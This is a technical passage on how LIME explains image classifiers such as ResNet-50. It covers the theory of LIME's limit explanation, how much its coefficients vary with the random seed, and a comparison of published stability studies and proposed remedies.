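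The constants $c$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of superpixels and the bandwidth. The formula is hard to read as it stands, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is very wide. All the weights then approach 1, $c$ approaches 1/4, and the three other constants approach −1/2, 1 and 0. That leaves $4\,\mathbb{E}[z_j f] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f]$. Since $z_j$ is 1 for half of the masks and 0 for the rest, $\mathbb{E}[z_j f]$ is half the average score of the images that show region $j$, and so

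$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{region } j \text{ shown}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)$$

The overall average lies midway between the average with the region shown and the average with it hidden, so the difference between those two averages is twice the gap between either one and the overall average.

For the photograph with a head, a body and a background, the eight tabby probabilities average 0.40, and the four from images that show the head average 0.70. The formula therefore gives the head a coefficient of $2 \times (0.70 - 0.40) = 0.60$, which matches the equally weighted fit. It also reproduces the other two coefficients.

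Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, which measures what a player adds to a group, averaged over every group of the other players. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that an equally weighted linear regression over all masks gives exactly the Banzhaf values, whatever the function. They code presence and absence as +1/2 and −1/2 and omit the intercept, but neither choice affects the coefficients over the full set of masks. So when the bandwidth is wide, a LIME coefficient has a clear meaning even if the surrogate fits badly. The default bandwidth comes close to equal weighting. With 50 superpixels, it raises the average visible share of the picture only from 50% to about 52%.

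### A detector that needs the whole shape

Garreau and Mardaoui next work out the limit explanation for two models simple enough to solve by hand. One is a shape detector for greyscale images, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Hidden areas are filled with black, so hiding any part of the shape makes the output 0.

If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. This is the ideal explanation. If the segmentation cuts the shape into $p$ pieces, the detector fires only when all $p$ superpixels are visible, which happens for a share $1/2^p$ of the masks. Given that one of them is visible, the share is $1/2^{p-1}$. The wide-bandwidth formula then gives each of the $p$ superpixels

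$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

and still gives 0 to the rest. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 perturbed images per run, and the coefficients matched the theory.

The importance is divided evenly among the pieces, but the total also shrinks with each added piece from the third on. The same algebra gives the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the unaltered image, for which the detector's actual output is always 1.

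| Pieces of the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients | Surrogate's prediction for the original | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With five pieces, the surrogate predicts 0.19 for an image that scores 1. Similarly, in benchmarks by Koriche and colleagues, LIME's linear model systematically failed to reproduce the classifier's output for the example being explained. Their method forces the linear model and the classifier to agree on that example. With ten pieces, only about one mask in a thousand would make the detector fire, so this might happen once or twice in a default run.

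When a network recognises a shape only if all of it is visible, and the shape is split between superpixels, the size of each piece has no effect on its coefficient. Suppose a network recognised a cat's face this way, and one superpixel contained the whole face. Its coefficient would be 1. If the border moved slightly, so that the tip of one ear fell into the superpixel of the curtain behind it, the face and the curtain would get 0.5 each, and LIME would highlight both. Highlighting the curtain would be correct in a narrow sense, since hiding that superpixel also hides part of the ear, but someone looking at the map would be unlikely to guess that a few pixels of ear were responsible.

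ResNet-50 surely doesn't need every piece of the cat, and many networks would recognise one with the tip of an ear missing. But for a detector that fires when *any* of the $p$ pieces is visible, the formula gives each piece a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$, exactly as it does for the detector that needs them all. In the earlier example of a network that needed only one of the cat's eyes, each eye got a coefficient of 0.35. Each eye would also get 0.35 if the network needed both to reach the same tabby probability. At the default bandwidth with 50 superpixels, the coefficients would be about 0.34 for the network that needs one eye and 0.36 for the network that needs both. A user can't tell from the highlighted regions whether the network needs all of them or only one.

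The fill can also erase the explanation of the shape detector. If a hidden superpixel is filled with its mean colour and that mean is brighter than the threshold, the detector keeps firing, so the superpixel's coefficient is 0.

### A model that adds up pixels

The other solvable model is linear. It multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. Because every pixel in superpixel $j$ switches together between its original value $\xi_u$ and the fill $\bar\xi_u$, the score of a perturbed image is

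$$f(x) = f(\bar\xi) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$. This is already a linear function of the mask. The surrogate can match it perfectly, and each coefficient is the inner sum, which adds up weight times (pixel minus fill) over the superpixel. The bandwidth drops out, and the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph is exactly right.

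The tabular version of LIME has no such guarantee. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied it first, in *Explaining the Explainer*, and found that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to its gradient. But they also found that a badly chosen bandwidth can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, and that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero. Tabular LIME replaces each number with a yes or no, depending on whether it falls in the same range as the original, so it loses information even about a linear model. With images, the perturbations already turn each superpixel on or off.

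For a linear model with a black fill, cutting a cat's face in two is harmless because the two new coefficients add up to the old one, and the tip of an ear gets only the small amount its own pixels contribute. The same shift in the border could therefore give the curtain anything from half the credit for the face to almost none, depending on how the network combines the parts. ResNet-50 is neither a strict detector nor a linear model, and the theory doesn't establish which it resembles more on a given photograph.

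LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to the region where the model is most sensitive, because it measures only the effect of replacing the existing pixels with the fill. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, a linear model had its largest weights in the lower right corner of a digit image, but both the pixels there and the fill were black. Hiding the corner changed nothing, so its coefficient was zero.

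LIME's default fill replaces a superpixel's pixels with their average colour, which can hide a model's reliance on colour. If a linear model gives all the pixels of a superpixel the same weight, it responds only to their average colour. The fill leaves that average and the model's score unchanged, so the superpixel's coefficient is zero however large the weight is. LIME could similarly miss a real network's reliance on the orange of a ginger cat's coat, since the patches that replace the fur are just as orange.

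### Agreement with integrated gradients

A smooth function is roughly linear over short distances, so the result for linear models might partly apply to neural networks too. To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui average the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, over 20 steps along a straight path from the photograph to the fully filled-in image. They don't use the gradient at the photograph alone because it can be close to zero everywhere when a network is very confident. They multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between pixel and fill, then add up the products within each superpixel. This is integrated gradients, an existing explanation method, summed over superpixels.

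They compared its top five regions with LIME's on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no regions in common.

| Network | Top five regions | Top ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
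| DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Chance, with 60 superpixels | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An index of 0.43 means that three out of five regions are shared. This overlap is far above chance, which is impressive for a linear approximation to networks with roughly 90 to 160 layers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. The approximation apparently gets worse as networks become more complex, although random variation in LIME's maps may explain part of the disagreement.

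The comparison is weaker evidence for LIME than it might look. Both methods used the same superpixels and the same fill, so a poor choice of either could mislead them in the same way. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the coefficients themselves differed considerably, and they didn't test ResNet-50 or check whether integrated gradients picked the right regions. The link between the methods also depends on the model being smooth. A random forest's output changes in steps, with zero gradient almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give every region zero while LIME could still produce a sensible map.

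### Adding up the cat classes

The formula for the limit explanation contains $f$ only inside averages. If $f$ is the sum of two functions, each of its coefficients is therefore the sum of the corresponding coefficients for those functions. Garreau and Mardaoui state this for the limit, up to sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty. It also holds exactly for a single run of 1,000 images if all three functions are explained with the same masks, because ridge regression computes the coefficients by multiplying the list of scores by a matrix that depends only on the masks, the weights and the penalty.

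To explain "any cat", the user can add each superpixel's coefficients for the five cat classes. This gives the same result as running LIME on the summed probability of those classes with the same masks. In the earlier example of the striped flank, the changes of −0.31 for tabby and +0.49 for tiger cat, together with the small changes in the other three classes, add up to +0.12 for "cat".

One run of the package is enough if the user requests all five classes and switches off the top-five option. The surrogate must keep all the superpixels, because if the user limits it to a few, the package may pick different ones for each class, and the sums then no longer match. The user can't add up the highlighted pictures either, because a region that ranks sixth for both tabby and tiger cat appears in neither picture but could easily come first for the sum.

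Linearity also means that, when LIME explains probabilities, each superpixel's coefficients for all 1,000 classes add up to exactly zero. This is because ResNet-50's probabilities always sum to 1, and a constant has a coefficient of zero for every superpixel. If the cat's ears have a coefficient of +0.3 for "tabby", the coefficients for the other 999 classes must sum to −0.3. Raw scores have no such constraint, but linearity still lets the user explain the difference between the tabby and tiger cat scores by subtracting one set of coefficients from the other. The user cannot calculate the coefficients for a probability from those for the raw scores, because softmax isn't linear.

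### How much noise 1,000 images leave

The convergence theorem gives no usable sample size, but a rough calculation does. Suppose all the images have equal weight and $n$ is much larger than the number of superpixels. The score of image $i$ is the limit surrogate's prediction plus a residual $r_i$. The residuals come from interactions between regions, which a linear model can't represent. They aren't measurement errors, since ResNet-50 gives the same image the same score every time. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the residuals.

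About half of the images show region $j$ and half hide it. Once the regression has accounted for the other regions, the error in the coefficient of region $j$ is roughly the average residual of the first half minus that of the second. Each average covers $n/2$ images and so has a variance of $2s^2/n$. The variances add up to $4s^2/n$, and the standard error is the square root:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

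For $s = 0.15$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.0095. The residual spread would be 0.15 if, for example, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the surrogate had an R² of 0.75. The approximations make little difference at this size. The default weights add about 3% to the error, and estimating 50 coefficients at once adds about another 3%. With 200 superpixels, estimating the coefficients at once would add about 12%.

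A coefficient of 0.2 is then more than 20 standard errors from zero, so a new seed will not change its sign. A region with a limit coefficient of 0.01 will get a negative coefficient in about one run in seven. Ranks are less stable than signs because the difference between two coefficients has a larger error, about 0.013. If the fifth and sixth regions differ by only 0.005 in the limit, they will swap places in more than a third of runs, which changes the highlighted picture. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images, and reducing it to 0.001 would take 90,000.

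The combined error of the 50 coefficients is about 0.07, so a run of 1,000 images would typically meet the tolerance of 0.1, for which the theorem's guarantee requires $10^{49}$ images. This calculation is only an approximation and doesn't replace that guarantee, but it suggests that the theorem's sample sizes are a poor guide to LIME's practical stability.

What matters for the map as a whole is the size of the noise relative to the coefficients. Dividing the total squared error of the coefficients by their total squared size gives, on the same assumptions,

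$$\frac{d}{n} \cdot \frac{1 - R^2}{R^2}$$

With 50 superpixels, 1,000 perturbed images and an R² of 0.5, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.05. With 200 superpixels, the same number of images and an R² of 0.1, it is 1.8, and the map is mostly noise. Rashid and colleagues found that the coefficients became smaller and more even as the number of superpixels grew. Such a map also varies more with the random seed.

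Liu and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure. The number of evaluations they need grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and the error depends on how far the function is from a linear one. In their tests on eight tabular datasets, the median relative squared error was at most 0.0012 with 20 evaluations per feature, the same ratio as 1,000 images for 50 superpixels. Such small errors suggest that the models' outputs are very nearly linear in which features are present, and the error for an image network could easily be much larger. Their method also pairs each mask with its exact opposite, which helped in their experiments and which LIME doesn't do.

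*Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that any method of estimating these equal-weight averages to within $\epsilon$ needs at least on the order of $1/\epsilon$ evaluations. The proof compares a region that never matters with one that raises the score from 0 to 1, but only for a share $2\epsilon$ of the possible settings of the other regions. The two cases produce identical scores unless a mask hits one of those settings. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, 100 random masks would miss them all about 13% of the time. A cat's tail would be such a region if it mattered only when the face, the ears and most of the body were hidden.

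### What more images cannot remove

A user can make the seed noise as small as they like by drawing more masks or by averaging the coefficients of several runs on the same segmentation. The estimates then approach the limit explanation. But that limit is an average over perturbed images, which depend on the segmentation and the fill, so a different segmentation or fill has a different limit.

Suppose a patch of striped fur has 50 white pixels of value 1 and 50 black pixels of value 0. A linear model gives each white pixel a weight of 0.01 and each black pixel a weight of 0, so the patch contributes 0.5 to the score. The table shows the limit coefficients for two segmentations and two fills.

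| Segmentation | Black fill | Mean-colour fill |
|---|---|---|
| One superpixel for the whole patch | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate superpixels for white and black | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The model and the photograph are the same in all four cases. With the black fill, the finer segmentation improves the explanation by assigning the whole contribution to the white stripes. With LIME's default fill, the finer segmentation makes the contribution vanish, because each stripe is already its own mean colour and filling it changes nothing. A linear surrogate fits exactly in every case, with an R² of 1 wherever there is variation to fit, so every seed gives essentially the same answer. Someone who ran LIME a hundred times with the default fill and the finer segmentation would get the same result every time and conclude that the stripes had no effect.

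## Repeated runs with different random seeds

An easy way to test LIME is to explain the same prediction twice with the same segmentation and fill. Only the random masks differ between the two runs, so any difference between the maps is noise from LIME's sampling.

With very few masks, this noise can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Take the photograph with three superpixels again, and write each mask in the order head, body, background, so that 110 shows the head and the body but hides the background. Run A draws 111, 101, 010 and 001. Run B draws 111, 110, 100 and 000. Fitting the surrogate to each set, with equal weights and no ridge penalty, gives these coefficients:

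| Region | Run A | Run B | All eight masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Background | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

Both runs rank the head first and the body second, but run A would highlight the background and run B would not. Run B's background coefficient comes from directly comparing the tabby probability with the background shown (0.80) and hidden (0.84). Run A has no two images that differ only in the background, so the surrogate estimates the background's effect indirectly. The body adds 0.20 when the other two regions are visible, but only 0.14 when neither is. The surrogate gives the body a fixed effect of 0.20, and the 0.06 difference ends up in the background's coefficient.

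Both surrogates have an R² of 1 because an intercept and three coefficients can match these four scores exactly. A perfect fit to one run's images therefore does not guarantee that another run would produce the same explanation.

A default run draws 1,000 masks, which reduces the standard error of a coefficient to about 0.01 in the rough calculation above. Whether that is small enough depends on the photograph and on what the user wants to stay the same from run to run.

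### Five seeds on ResNet-50

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how much the maps of seven explanation methods change with arbitrary settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet validation photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and a version of each trained to be less sensitive to small changes in individual pixels. For LIME, they divided each photograph into 50 superpixels with SLIC and compared the map from seed 0 with the maps from seeds 1 to 4.

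One measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which slides a small window over two pictures and compares brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. Identical pictures score 1. LIME's mean score was 0.56 on ResNet-50 and 0.59 on GoogLeNet. Meaningful Perturbation, a method that learns which parts of a picture to blur, scored 0.72 on ResNet-50 when only its seed changed.

A score of 0.56 doesn't mean that nearly half of the highlighted regions changed. Inside a superpixel, a LIME map has the same value everywhere, so only the brightness part of SSIM matters there. For maps scaled to between −1 and 1, and with scikit-image's usual constants, two flat patches with values $a$ and $b$ have a similarity of

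$$\frac{2ab + 0.0004}{a^2 + b^2 + 0.0004}$$

If the most important region has the value 1.0 in one run and 0.9 in the next, its similarity is 0.99. If a patch of carpet goes from 0.05 to −0.05, a change of the same size, its similarity is −0.85. SSIM also weights regions by area, so a photograph of a small cat on a large carpet could have a low SSIM even if every seed highlighted the same parts of the cat.

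Another of their measures has the opposite problem. It compares two maps by correlating the strength and direction of the edges in each part. LIME scored high on this measure, but a high score reveals very little about the explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the segmentation is responsible. The only edges in a LIME map are the borders between superpixels, which are the same for every seed. The measure also ignores which side of an edge is brighter, so two maps would still match perfectly if the second run reversed the sign of every coefficient.

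Bansal and colleagues also checked whether a new seed changes a map's scores on tests of accuracy. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as regions are added in order of importance. For ResNet-50 it averaged 0.72, and its standard deviation across seeds for a single photograph averaged only 0.04. The error in locating the main object averaged 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.16. So the seed often changed which part of the picture the map highlighted, but it had much less effect on the insertion score. That could happen if most of the reordering involved regions with similar effects. Averages over a whole dataset hide this variation because errors on individual photographs cancel out, so they don't show how reliable the explanation of a single cat photograph is.

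The version of LIME in this experiment may differ slightly from the package's. Bansal and colleagues describe it as greying out the hidden regions and weighting images by Euclidean distance, but they also say they kept the package's other defaults, which include cosine distance. If they used Euclidean distance with the default bandwidth, much of the instability would come from that choice. They compared 500 with 1,000 perturbed images in a separate test, so the seed test probably used one of those numbers.

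### Sign flips and rank changes

A region can change sign between runs, or keep its sign but move up or down the ranking. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues measured these two changes separately in *SLICE* (2024). They ran LIME 20 times on each of 50 photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset and 50 from Pascal VOC 2007, with both ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

For signs, they use entropy. If a region's coefficient is positive with probability $p_+$ and negative with probability $p_-$, its sign entropy is

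$$H = -p_+ \log_2 p_+ - p_- \log_2 p_-$$

A region that is positive in half of the runs has an entropy of 1, one that is positive in 95% of runs has 0.29, and one that never changes sign has 0. Bora and colleagues estimate the probability of each sign from a smooth curve fitted to the region's 20 coefficients, rather than by counting runs. A region with coefficients close to zero can therefore have an entropy above 0 even if all 20 have the same sign. They then average the entropy over all regions.

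For ranks, they use rank-biased overlap. Let $A_k$ be the share of the top $k$ regions that two runs have in common. The overlap is

$$(1-p)\sum_{k \ge 1} p^{k-1} A_k$$

with $p$ set to 0.2. The weights are then 0.8 for $A_1$, 0.16 for $A_2$ and 0.032 for $A_3$, so the result mostly depends on whether both runs put the same region first. Their combined consistency score is one minus the average sign entropy, multiplied by the average rank overlap. It is 1 when nothing changes.

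The supplement to *SLICE* reports how far LIME fell behind the stabilised version that Bora and colleagues propose, which is also called SLICE. Since no score can exceed 1, these gaps put a ceiling on LIME's own scores:

| Photographs and network | Median gain of SLICE over LIME | LIME's score on at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.35 or less |
| Pets, Inception v3 | 0.76 | 0.24 or less |
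| Pascal, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.40 or less |
| Pascal, Inception v3 | 0.60 | 0.40 or less |

A score of 0.35 could come, for example, from an average sign entropy of 0.3 and a rank overlap of 0.5.

One example in the SLICE paper is a pet photograph that Inception v3 labelled "Egyptian cat" with probability 0.45. Some superpixels were among LIME's five most positive in one run and its five most negative in another. In four runs shown in the supplement, LIME's positive regions were scattered over the cat and sometimes fell on the background, while SLICE's were always on the cat and kept the same order. This makes SLICE's map more plausible as well as more stable, but a network could well use the background, so the location of the regions isn't evidence that the map is faithful.

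The probability of 0.45 may partly explain the flips. If much of the remaining probability went to other kinds of cat, competition between the classes could have left ordinary cat features with a net effect close to zero, where a little noise can change the sign.

These tests use a reimplementation of LIME that fills hidden superpixels with black, which Bora and colleagues treat as the original method's fill. The LIME package uses each superpixel's mean colour, so their results apply to a harsher fill than most users get.

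### Why another study found close agreement

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, a study of fills, found a rank agreement of 0.889 for plain LIME with the default settings. They ran it 10 times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 and a fixed segmentation. Their measure is Kendall's W. With $m$ runs that each rank $n$ regions, it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

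where $S$ adds up how far each region's total rank is from the average total, squared. W is 1 if all runs agree, and for ten random rankings it would average 0.1.

A W of 0.889 over ten runs corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 between two runs. With ten regions, a typical region moves one or two places in the ranking from run to run. Ordinary sampling noise can explain this. If the noise in each coefficient is about 0.01, as estimated above, we'd expect a correlation of 0.88 when the ten coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.025.

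Most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the other two experiments probably comes from differences in how they were measured. The table compares two runs that rank the same ten regions in the same order, except that two of them trade places.

| Measure | First and second regions swap | Fifth and sixth regions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kendall's W | 0.99 | 0.99 |
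| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.2$ | 0.20 | over 0.99 |
| Jaccard index of the top five | 1 | 0.67 |

If the cat's left and right ears swap first and second place, Kendall's W barely changes and SLICE's measure of rank falls to 0.2. The highlighted picture stays the same because it shows both ears either way. If the fifth and sixth regions swap, the picture changes but SLICE's measure hardly changes. For someone who looks only at the five highlighted regions, the Jaccard index is the most relevant of the four measures.

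Lindl and colleagues also ranked only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients (ignoring sign), where noise matters least. A measure over all regions, such as the average sign entropy in SLICE, includes every patch of wall whose coefficient is near zero. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs and all regions. That measure would probably give plain LIME a score lower than 0.88 on the same photographs.

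The settings differ too. Bora and colleagues used 500 perturbed images per run when they compared fills. If their main experiment also used 500, its noise was about 40% higher than it would have been with 1,000. The number of regions also matters because smaller regions usually have smaller coefficients, while the noise stays about the same.

The effect of the black fill on LIME's stability is harder to predict. When Bora and colleagues compared fills on a pet photograph with Inception v3, black made the class probability vary more than any blur did. A wider spread of scores can mean larger coefficients as well as more noise, so black makes LIME less stable only if it lowers the surrogate's R². Rashid and colleagues give an example with ResNet-50 and a photograph of an indigo bunting, a bird. Most perturbed images kept a high score with the mean-colour fill, while a black fill spread the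 scores over the whole range and gave the surrogate more variation to fit.

The choice of kernel probably explains the worst results in the literature. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They kept the quickshift superpixels fixed and compared the top 20 regions. Even with more than 2,000 perturbed images, the average Jaccard index was only about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. In one example, the index stayed below 0.4 with 16,384 images. They used Euclidean distance with the default bandwidth of 0.25, which gives almost every perturbed image a weight near zero, and the surrogate's R² was also close to zero. Their results are a good reason to avoid that combination, but they don't show how stable LIME is with the package's default cosine distance.

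### Drawing more images until the ranking settles

The most direct remedy for seed noise is to draw more masks. How many a user needs depends on the gap between the regions to be ranked. On the same assumptions as the earlier standard error, the difference between two coefficients has an error of $2\sqrt{2}\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the spread of the surrogate's residuals and $n$ is the number of images. For a gap $g$ to be twice that error, LIME needs

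$$n = \frac{32\,s^2}{g^2}$$

With $s = 0.15$, this gives:

| Gap between two coefficients | Perturbed images needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 288 |
| 0.02 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 7,200 |
| 0.005 | 28,800 |
| 0.001 | 720,000 |

A fixed number of masked images is therefore more than some photographs need and far too few for others. S-LIME, a variant from 2021, uses a statistical test to choose the number. By the central limit theorem, an average over many randomly masked images has an approximately normal error, so S-LIME can estimate whether new masks would be likely to change the result, and it draws more images if they would.

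S-LIME has an advantage over most of the other remedies because it still estimates the same quantities as LIME. It takes longer to run, and Tan and colleagues describe the increase as substantial. No number of images can settle a true tie. If the network responds equally to a cat's left and right eyes and they lie in separate superpixels, their limit coefficients are the same and their order stays random. A program that kept adding images until one region ranked clearly higher would never stop, so it needs a maximum number of images. For a tie, it would be more useful to report that the two regions can't be separated than to rank them.

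### Adding a prior

BayLIME, also from 2021, stabilises the coefficients by combining them with information from elsewhere. It replaces the surrogate with a Bayesian linear model, whose coefficients are weighted averages of a prior guess and the estimate from the perturbed images. In the simplest case, for one region,

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_0\,\beta_{\text{prior}} + w\,\hat\beta}{w_0 + w}$$

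where $w_0$ is the confidence in the prior and $w$ grows with the number of images. Suppose that two runs give a cat's ear coefficients of 0.05 and −0.01, and that the prior is 0.10 with the same weight as the data. The new coefficients are 0.075 and 0.045. The sign no longer flips, and the difference between the runs is half as large, because the prior is the same in both.

If a cushion had a true coefficient of −0.01 and the prior wrongly gave it 0.10, the same arithmetic would give a BayLIME coefficient of about 0.045 every time. This is because a confident prior makes the explanation stable whether or not the prior is right.

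Without a prior, BayLIME behaves like LIME. Bora and colleagues tested it with priors from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's internal layers. With ResNet-50, SLICE's median lead was 0.50 over BayLIME and 0.65 over LIME on the pet photographs, and 0.48 and 0.60 on the Pascal ones, which suggests that the priors helped somewhat. But on the Pascal photographs with Inception v3, SLICE's lead was larger over BayLIME (0.67) than over LIME (0.60). For the Egyptian cat, BayLIME's positive and negative regions never overlapped, although their order still changed. Using Grad-CAM also loses one of LIME's main advantages, because it requires access to the inside of the network.

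### Removing regions and softening the fill

One of SLICE's two changes to LIME is to remove regions whose sign is uncertain. SLICE draws 10,000 new sets, with replacement, from one set of perturbed images. It fits a ridge regression to each set and computes every region's sign entropy across the fits. If a region's entropy is above zero, SLICE stops hiding it and leaves it out of the explanation. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining regions, usually until no unstable ones are left.

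A region that SLICE always leaves out can't change sign, so part of the improvement comes simply from leaving regions out. This may suit a user who wants only the clearest regions, but the user can no longer tell a region that has no effect from one whose effect depends on the rest of the picture. The background in the three-region photograph has an effect that depends on the rest of the picture, and its average effect is so close to zero that SLICE might well remove it.

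SLICE also changes the fill by slightly blurring the hidden superpixels. For each photograph and network, it picks the blur strength that gives the surrogate the highest adjusted R², a version of R² with a penalty for the number of regions.

For ResNet-50, nearly all of the gain came from the blur. The full method beat blurring alone by a median of only 0.02 on the pet photographs and 0.01 on the Pascal ones, but it beat removing regions alone by 0.51 on both. For Inception v3, removing regions as well as blurring added 0.20 on the pet photographs and 0.22 on the Pascal ones.

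The earlier formula for noise relative to signal, $\frac{d}{n} \cdot \frac{1-R^2}{R^2}$, helps explain why blurring works so well. A slight blur barely changes the picture, and a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes, so the surrogate fits better. With 50 superpixels and 1,000 images, raising R² from 0.1 to 0.99 would reduce the ratio from 0.45 to 0.0005.

But a coefficient from SLICE, the blurred version of LIME, describes how the score responds when a region loses some fine detail. Most people who look at a highlighted ear would assume that it describes what happens when the ear is gone. Bora and colleagues show blur strengths from 0.1 to 1 pixel. A blur of 1 pixel softens the texture of a cat's fur but leaves the stripes, ears and eyes clearly visible. At 0.1 pixels, each pixel's neighbours get a weight of about 10⁻²², so the blurred region is practically identical to the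 original. Choosing the blur by R² makes this mismatch worse, because it favours the blur strength at which the score responds most linearly.

SLICE also takes longer, at 44.73 seconds per photograph on ResNet-50, compared with 11.73 for LIME and 11.87 for BayLIME. In the same time, plain LIME could score almost four times as many perturbed images, which would roughly halve its seed noise. It is therefore fairer to compare any slower method with LIME given the same running time.

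### Changing which masks LIME draws

Tan and colleagues' alternative, GLIME, builds the kernel into the sampling. The version called GLIME-Binomial gives every image the same weight but shows each region with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. It has the same limit explanation as LIME with the Euclidean kernel, and it spends no time on images that hardly count. The table gives the average Jaccard index of the top 20 regions over ten seeds, along with the chance of hiding a region according to this formula.

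| Bandwidth | Chance of hiding a region | 128 images | 256 images | 512 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.688 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.676 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.661 |

Judging by the formula, the near-perfect indices for a bandwidth of 0.25 probably mean very little. With 50 superpixels and 1,024 images, only about one run in 170 would hide any region. In the other runs, every "perturbed" image would be the original photograph, so the surrogate would give all regions the same coefficient and the program would break the ties in the same way every time. The code may differ from the formula, since the indices are slightly below 1 and rise with the number of images. But even with the package's kernel, which has an extra factor of two in the exponent,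 a run would hide a region only about 17 times in total and would never hide most of the 50 regions.

The last row is more informative about ordinary LIME. At a bandwidth of 5, GLIME-Binomial hides almost half of the regions and weights all images equally, which is very close to what the package does with its default cosine kernel. An index of 0.661 means that two runs of 1,024 images share about 16 of their top 20 regions. This is much better than the 0.4 that Tan and colleagues found for LIME with the badly matched kernel, and it fits reasonably well with the rank agreement of 0.889 for the ten largest coefficients. They also found that, at small bandwidths, removing the weighting made LIME more stable than removing the ridge penalty did, which supports the view that the kernel caused the instability.

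GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding regions, then fits a linear model to the changes in the score. At a bandwidth of 0.25, its index was 0.872 with 128 images and 0.911 with 1,024. It needs no fill, so it avoids the choice between grey, black and mean colour. But it measures how sensitive the score is to small disturbances in a region, which is closer to a gradient than to the effect of removing a cat's ear.

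The stratified sampling of Rashid and colleagues draws images with few, intermediate and many hidden superpixels equally often, then corrects the weights. They tested it with ResNet-50 on 150 ImageNet photographs, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, 1,000 perturbed images and ten runs per setting. They measured how much of the possible range the network's scores covered, how much the coefficients varied (their standard deviation divided by their mean) and the surrogate's R², but not agreement between the runs. With ordinary sampling, some photographs had nearly uniform coefficients, especially with 200 superpixels. Stratified sampling gave more varied coefficients and a higher R² on average. When ordinary sampling already covered a good range of scores, the two methods gave similar maps.

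More varied coefficients aren't necessarily more stable. The correction gives most of the stratified images very little weight. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, 1,000 stratified images with 50 superpixels carry about as much information as 246 equally weighted ones, so the seed noise should roughly double. With 200 superpixels, the effective size is 125, fewer than the number of coefficients. A linear model with 200 coefficients can match 125 images very closely by chance, and noise makes coefficients more varied, so some of the reported improvement could be noise. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Rashid and colleagues averaged ten runs in their hyena example and the map highlighted the same part of the picture with all four segmentations. Comparing the top regions across the ten runs would settle the question.

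### Removing the randomness

*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) replaces the random masks with a fixed search through neighbouring superpixels. It first hides one superpixel at a time and keeps the resulting image only if the classifier's probability for the class stays above a threshold. This threshold is the classifier's average probability for that class on a small set of correctly classified images. The search then extends each kept mask by hiding a neighbouring superpixel, applies the same test, and repeats until it finds no new images to keep.

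The aim is to avoid perturbed images that look unlike the training data, on the assumption that the classifier will be less confident about them. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar applied the method to chest X-rays and reported 100% stability under identical conditions. This result is guaranteed because the method makes no random choices, so the same input always produces the same output.

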